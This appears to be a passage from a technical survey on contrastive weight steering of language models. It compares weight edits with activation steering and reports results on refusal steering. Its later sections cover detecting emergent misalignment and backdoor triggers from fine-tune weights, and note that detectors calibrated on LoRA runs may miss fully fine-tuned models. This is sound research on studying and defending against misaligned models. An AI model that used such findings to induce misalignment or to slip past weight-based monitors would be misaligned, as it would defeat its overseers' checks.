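Whereas decomposition tries to explain a model's existing weights, contrastive weight steering changes them by adding a direction that represents the difference between two behaviours. Fierro and Roger introduced the method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) and tested it on reducing sycophancy and inducing misalignment. They found that it often generalised further beyond the training examples than activation steering before it harmed the model's general abilities. Later experiments on other behaviours suggest that part of this advantage may come from training the edit, regardless of whether it is applied to weights or activations.

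### From task vectors to contrasts

Ilharco and colleagues introduced the underlying arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). They fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights θ₀ from the new ones, which gives a task vector τ. The edited model has weights

θ₀ + λτ.

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ makes the model worse at the task. Adding several task vectors to the weights gives one model that can do several tasks.

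A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes unrelated to the intended behaviour. Contrastive weight steering removes some of these:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model towards the behaviour, giving weights θ⁺.
2. Fine-tune another copy towards the opposite behaviour, giving θ⁻.
3. Subtract the second weight change from the first: Δ = (θ⁺ − θ₀) − (θ⁻ − θ₀) = θ⁺ − θ⁻.
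4. Add a multiple to the original model: θ′ = θ₀ + αΔ.

Suppose both sets of training answers are short, and learning to give short answers raises one weight by 0.3 in both copies. Learning the behaviour changes another weight by +1 in the first copy and −1 in the second. The entries in Δ for these weights are 0 and 2, so the change for short answers cancels. Difference of means cancels shared features of activations in the same way. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had also used differences between models trained on contrasting styles.

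### A weight edit and a fixed vector in one layer

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write activation steering and weight edits as changes to a layer that computes Wh + b, where h is the layer's input. Activation steering changes only b, so it adds the same vector for every input. A weight edit replaces W with W + αΔW, which adds αΔWh to the output, so the change depends on h.

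Take α = 1 and ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]], which adds the input's first entry to the output's second entry. The table compares it with the steering vector (0, 1):

| Input h | Weight edit adds | Steering vector adds |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The weight edit and the vector have the same average effect on these inputs. But suppose the first entry is high when a user has stated an opinion, and the second makes the model disagree. The weight edit then makes the model disagree more with users who have stated an opinion and less with others, while the vector makes it disagree more with everyone.

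This ΔW has rank one. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a rank-one LoRA is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. CLAS learns the strength w·h + b, so it amounts to a rank-one weight edit plus a fixed vector. A contrastive weight direction usually has a higher rank and covers many matrices, so it can also push different inputs in different directions.

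*Personality Vector* (2025) gives some evidence that weight changes can be selective. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B for personality traits changed its activations on a personality questionnaire, with the change growing in later layers, but made no significant difference on maths problems.

### Refusing harmful requests

In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reimplemented contrastive weight steering to make six Llama and Gemma models refuse five kinds of request: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each kind, they fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same harmful prompts, one with refusals as the answers and the other with the openings of compliant answers. They then tested each edited model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

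They also developed a restricted edit. This first estimates which output channels of the MLP layers contribute most to refusing instead of complying, then trains only the top 15–20% of them, less than 5% of the model's parameters. The table shows results for Gemma-3-4B. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones:

| Request | Unedited | Full edit, α = 0.5 | Full edit, α = 1 | Full edit, α = 1.5 | Full edit, α = 2 | Restricted edit |
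|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 59.4 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 2.2 | 96.0 / 7.8 | 99.2 / 42.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 |
| Hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 78.0 / 0.6 | 86.4 / 1.0 | 92.4 / 1.4 | 96.8 / 4.2 | 91.0 / 1.2 |
| Health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 13.4 / 0.6 | 47.2 / 4.2 | 89.0 / 40.2 | 99.0 / 89.2 | 52.2 / 9.6 |
| Legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 2.2 / 0.6 | 23.8 / 3.2 | 81.8 / 34.4 | 96.6 / 86.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 |
| Sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 47.8 / 0.8 | 83.0 / 3.6 | 99.0 / 32.2 | 100.0 / 82.0 | 74.2 / 3.2 |

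Kasliwal and colleagues describe a threshold at which a small increase in strength makes the model start refusing harmless prompts. They argue that no setting of the full edit is as good as the restricted edit on the last three kinds of request. But for sexual content, the model refused 8.8 points more harmful prompts and only 0.4 points more harmless ones with the full edit at α = 1 than with the restricted edit. For health advice, the full edit might match the restricted one at a strength slightly above 1, but they tested nothing between 1 and 1.5.

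Activation steering did much worse on this model, refusing 90.2% of crime requests but also 68.0% of harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it refused 84.6% of crime requests and 25.0% of harmless prompts, while a weight edit covering all the MLP output matrices refused 86.0% and 15.4%. However, activation steering used a single general refusal vector per model, found by PCA and applied at one strength, whereas the weight edits had a separate direction and strength for each kind of request.

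With conditional activation steering, which adds the vector only when a second direction detects a harmful prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of crime requests and 1.8% of harmless prompts. This is far more selective than the weight edit, although Gemma-3-4B refused 19.4% of harmless prompts with the same method. Much of the weight edits' selectivity may therefore come from letting the effect depend on the input, which activation steering can also do.

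Subtracting the opposite fine-tune seems to matter. Models fine-tuned only to refuse rejected between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the model and the kind of request. But Kasliwal's team applied the full weight change in these models. Scaling it down, as one can with any task vector, would have been a fairer test of the subtraction.

The restricted edits mostly preserved general ability on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 1.5 points of the unedited model, and scores on school maths within 2.5. Instruction following fell by up to 8.5 points. The edits also generalised to harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B refused 32.0% of these requests before the edits and between 53.4% and 92.4% after. There are no matching scores for activation steering, so these results can't show whether weight steering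 generalises further for the same loss of general ability, as Fierro and Roger claim.

### Training both kinds of edit

Difference of means requires no training, so comparing it with a weight edit changes two things at once. Xu and colleagues separated them by training a weight matrix, a LoRA and a steering vector with the same objectives. They edited one layer of each model and scored the answers with AxBench's harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 2, on ten of its concepts:

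| Edit | Gemma-2-9B, ordinary objective | Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary objective | Qwen2.5-7B, SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | 1.45 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Trained vector | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.65 |

The ordinary objective makes answers with the concept more likely. Xu's team designed SPLIT, which also widens the gap between answers with and without the concept while keeping both reasonably likely. Difference of means scored only 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen, but a trained vector did about as well as the trained weights on Gemma and better than the weight matrix on Qwen. In this test, training the edit mattered more than whether it changed weights or activations.

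The result may not hold for full contrastive weight steering. Each of Xu's weight edits came from a single fine-tune restricted to one layer, without subtracting an opposite fine-tune. Xu also tested only ten concepts, and a preference for mentioning a concept is simpler than a behaviour such as sycophancy.

Xu and colleagues also compared how each edit's effects change with its strength. For each question, they took one answer with the concept and one without. If the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the concept and the total probability is 0.04. With all three kinds of edit, the logarithm of the odds rose roughly linearly at first and then levelled off, while the total probability fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction. Xu and colleagues use the total to measure whether the model can still do the task. This measure is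 imperfect because the total may also fall when steering shifts probability to other good answers.

### Converting a weight edit into a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, measure how much of a weight edit a fixed vector can reproduce. They write a layer's activation as h(x, s), where x is the input and s is the strength of the weight edit. The steering vector is the average over inputs of

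∂h(x, s)/∂s at s = 0.

In the one-layer example above, this derivative is ΔWh, and its average over the three inputs is (0, 1), the steering vector in the table. The average discards the differences between inputs. The derivative also leaves out how edits in successive layers compound. If two layers each multiply their input by 1 + s, the output is multiplied by 1 + 2s + s², but the derivative accounts for only the 2s term. The resulting estimate is 1.20 instead of 1.21 at s = 0.1, and 3 instead of 4 at s = 1.

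Kunda and colleagues trained LoRAs for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on about 10,000 examples each. They tested three small models with every combination of the styles, and a classifier checked whether the requested styles appeared:

| Method | Layers edited | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | All | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
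| Steering vectors from those weight changes | One | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
| Difference of means | One | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

The methods in the first two rows change different numbers of layers, so the gap between them isn't due only to ignoring the input. The methods in the last two rows both use one layer, and the vectors derived from weights led by 31 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by only 9 on Mistral-7B and 6 on Gemma-4-E2B. Training on thousands of examples can therefore produce a better vector than subtracting averages, although the benefit varies greatly. The classifier did not otherwise check the quality of the answers.

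Activation steering comes closer to fine-tuning if the added vector can change with the input. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained such edits, applying them after each layer's output joins the residual stream. Average accuracy was within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters.

They also show that weight edits and activation edits can't always replace each other. Suppose a layer computes x + ReLU(x), which gives 2 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. Doubling the layer's output weights changes these to 3 and −1. An activation edit that multiplies the sum by a constant can't do this, because the constant that turns 2 into 3 also turns −1 into −1.5. Training both kinds of edit together beat either alone by up to 3.8%.

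In some models, even fixed vectors, which don't depend on the input, are enough. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* fitted vectors to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on image and video generators. On the video model Wan2.1, the vectors recovered 111.9% of the improvement, compared with 69.7% for a low-rank copy of the weight update. The benefit of a weight edit's dependence on the input therefore varies with the model and what it has learned.

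### Detecting what fine-tuning has taught a model

A weight direction can also be used to detect a behaviour. Fierro and Roger made an "evil" direction from two opposed fine-tunes and measured its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs. They report preliminary evidence that a high similarity can reveal emergent misalignment. This test doesn't require prompts that trigger the bad behaviour, so it might catch behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary testing. However, someone must already suspect the behaviour to make a direction for it.

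*Watch the Weights* (2025) finds directions without requiring anyone to name a behaviour in advance. It computes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights at each layer, then uses SVD to find the directions along which the change writes most strongly. While the model runs, the method flags inputs whose activations align unusually well with these directions compared with those of harmless prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method caught 56–100% of prompts that trigger a backdoor, a hidden behaviour tied to a particular input, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of others. However, the method can detect only behaviours that appear in its calibration data.

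An alternative is to compare the activations of the two models and have a language model describe the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that earlier work never compared this approach with the weight-based one. The published scores can't show which is better, because one line of work counts flagged prompts and the other rates descriptions of whole models.

The type of fine-tuning can also change what a detector finds. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, and on secure code for comparison. With LoRA, insecure code moved the model's activations about 8 units towards a misalignment direction, while secure code barely moved them. Full fine-tuning of the chat model moved them the other way for both kinds of code, by amounts that did not reliably differ.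 A detector calibrated on LoRA runs could therefore fail to detect training on the same insecure code when the model is fully fine-tuned. This experiment measured activations, but a weight direction built from LoRAs also needs to be tested on fully fine-tuned models.

### Where an edit works and where the behaviour is computed

A contrastive weight direction summarises how two models differ across many matrices. That difference can include any number of computations, and the direction doesn't show which of them produces the behaviour. Researchers can rank its parts by SVD or convert it into steering vectors, but they still have to interpret the results.

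Successfully steering a model by editing specific channels is weak evidence that the original model computed the behaviour in those channels. Fine-tuning can apparently build a similar behaviour in parts of the network that contributed little to it before. Kasliwal and colleagues tested this by training the least important channels instead of the most important ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts averaged 20 points higher when the most important channels were trained. On Gemma-3-4B, the difference was under 4 points. For hate speech, that model refused 87.0% of prompts after training the least important channels and 91.0% after training the most important ones.

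*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that removing a small set of directions from a misaligned model's activations eliminated the misalignment, but removing the same directions from the gradients during training did not prevent it. Training could therefore produce misaligned behaviour that depended on those directions without directly changing the weights along them.
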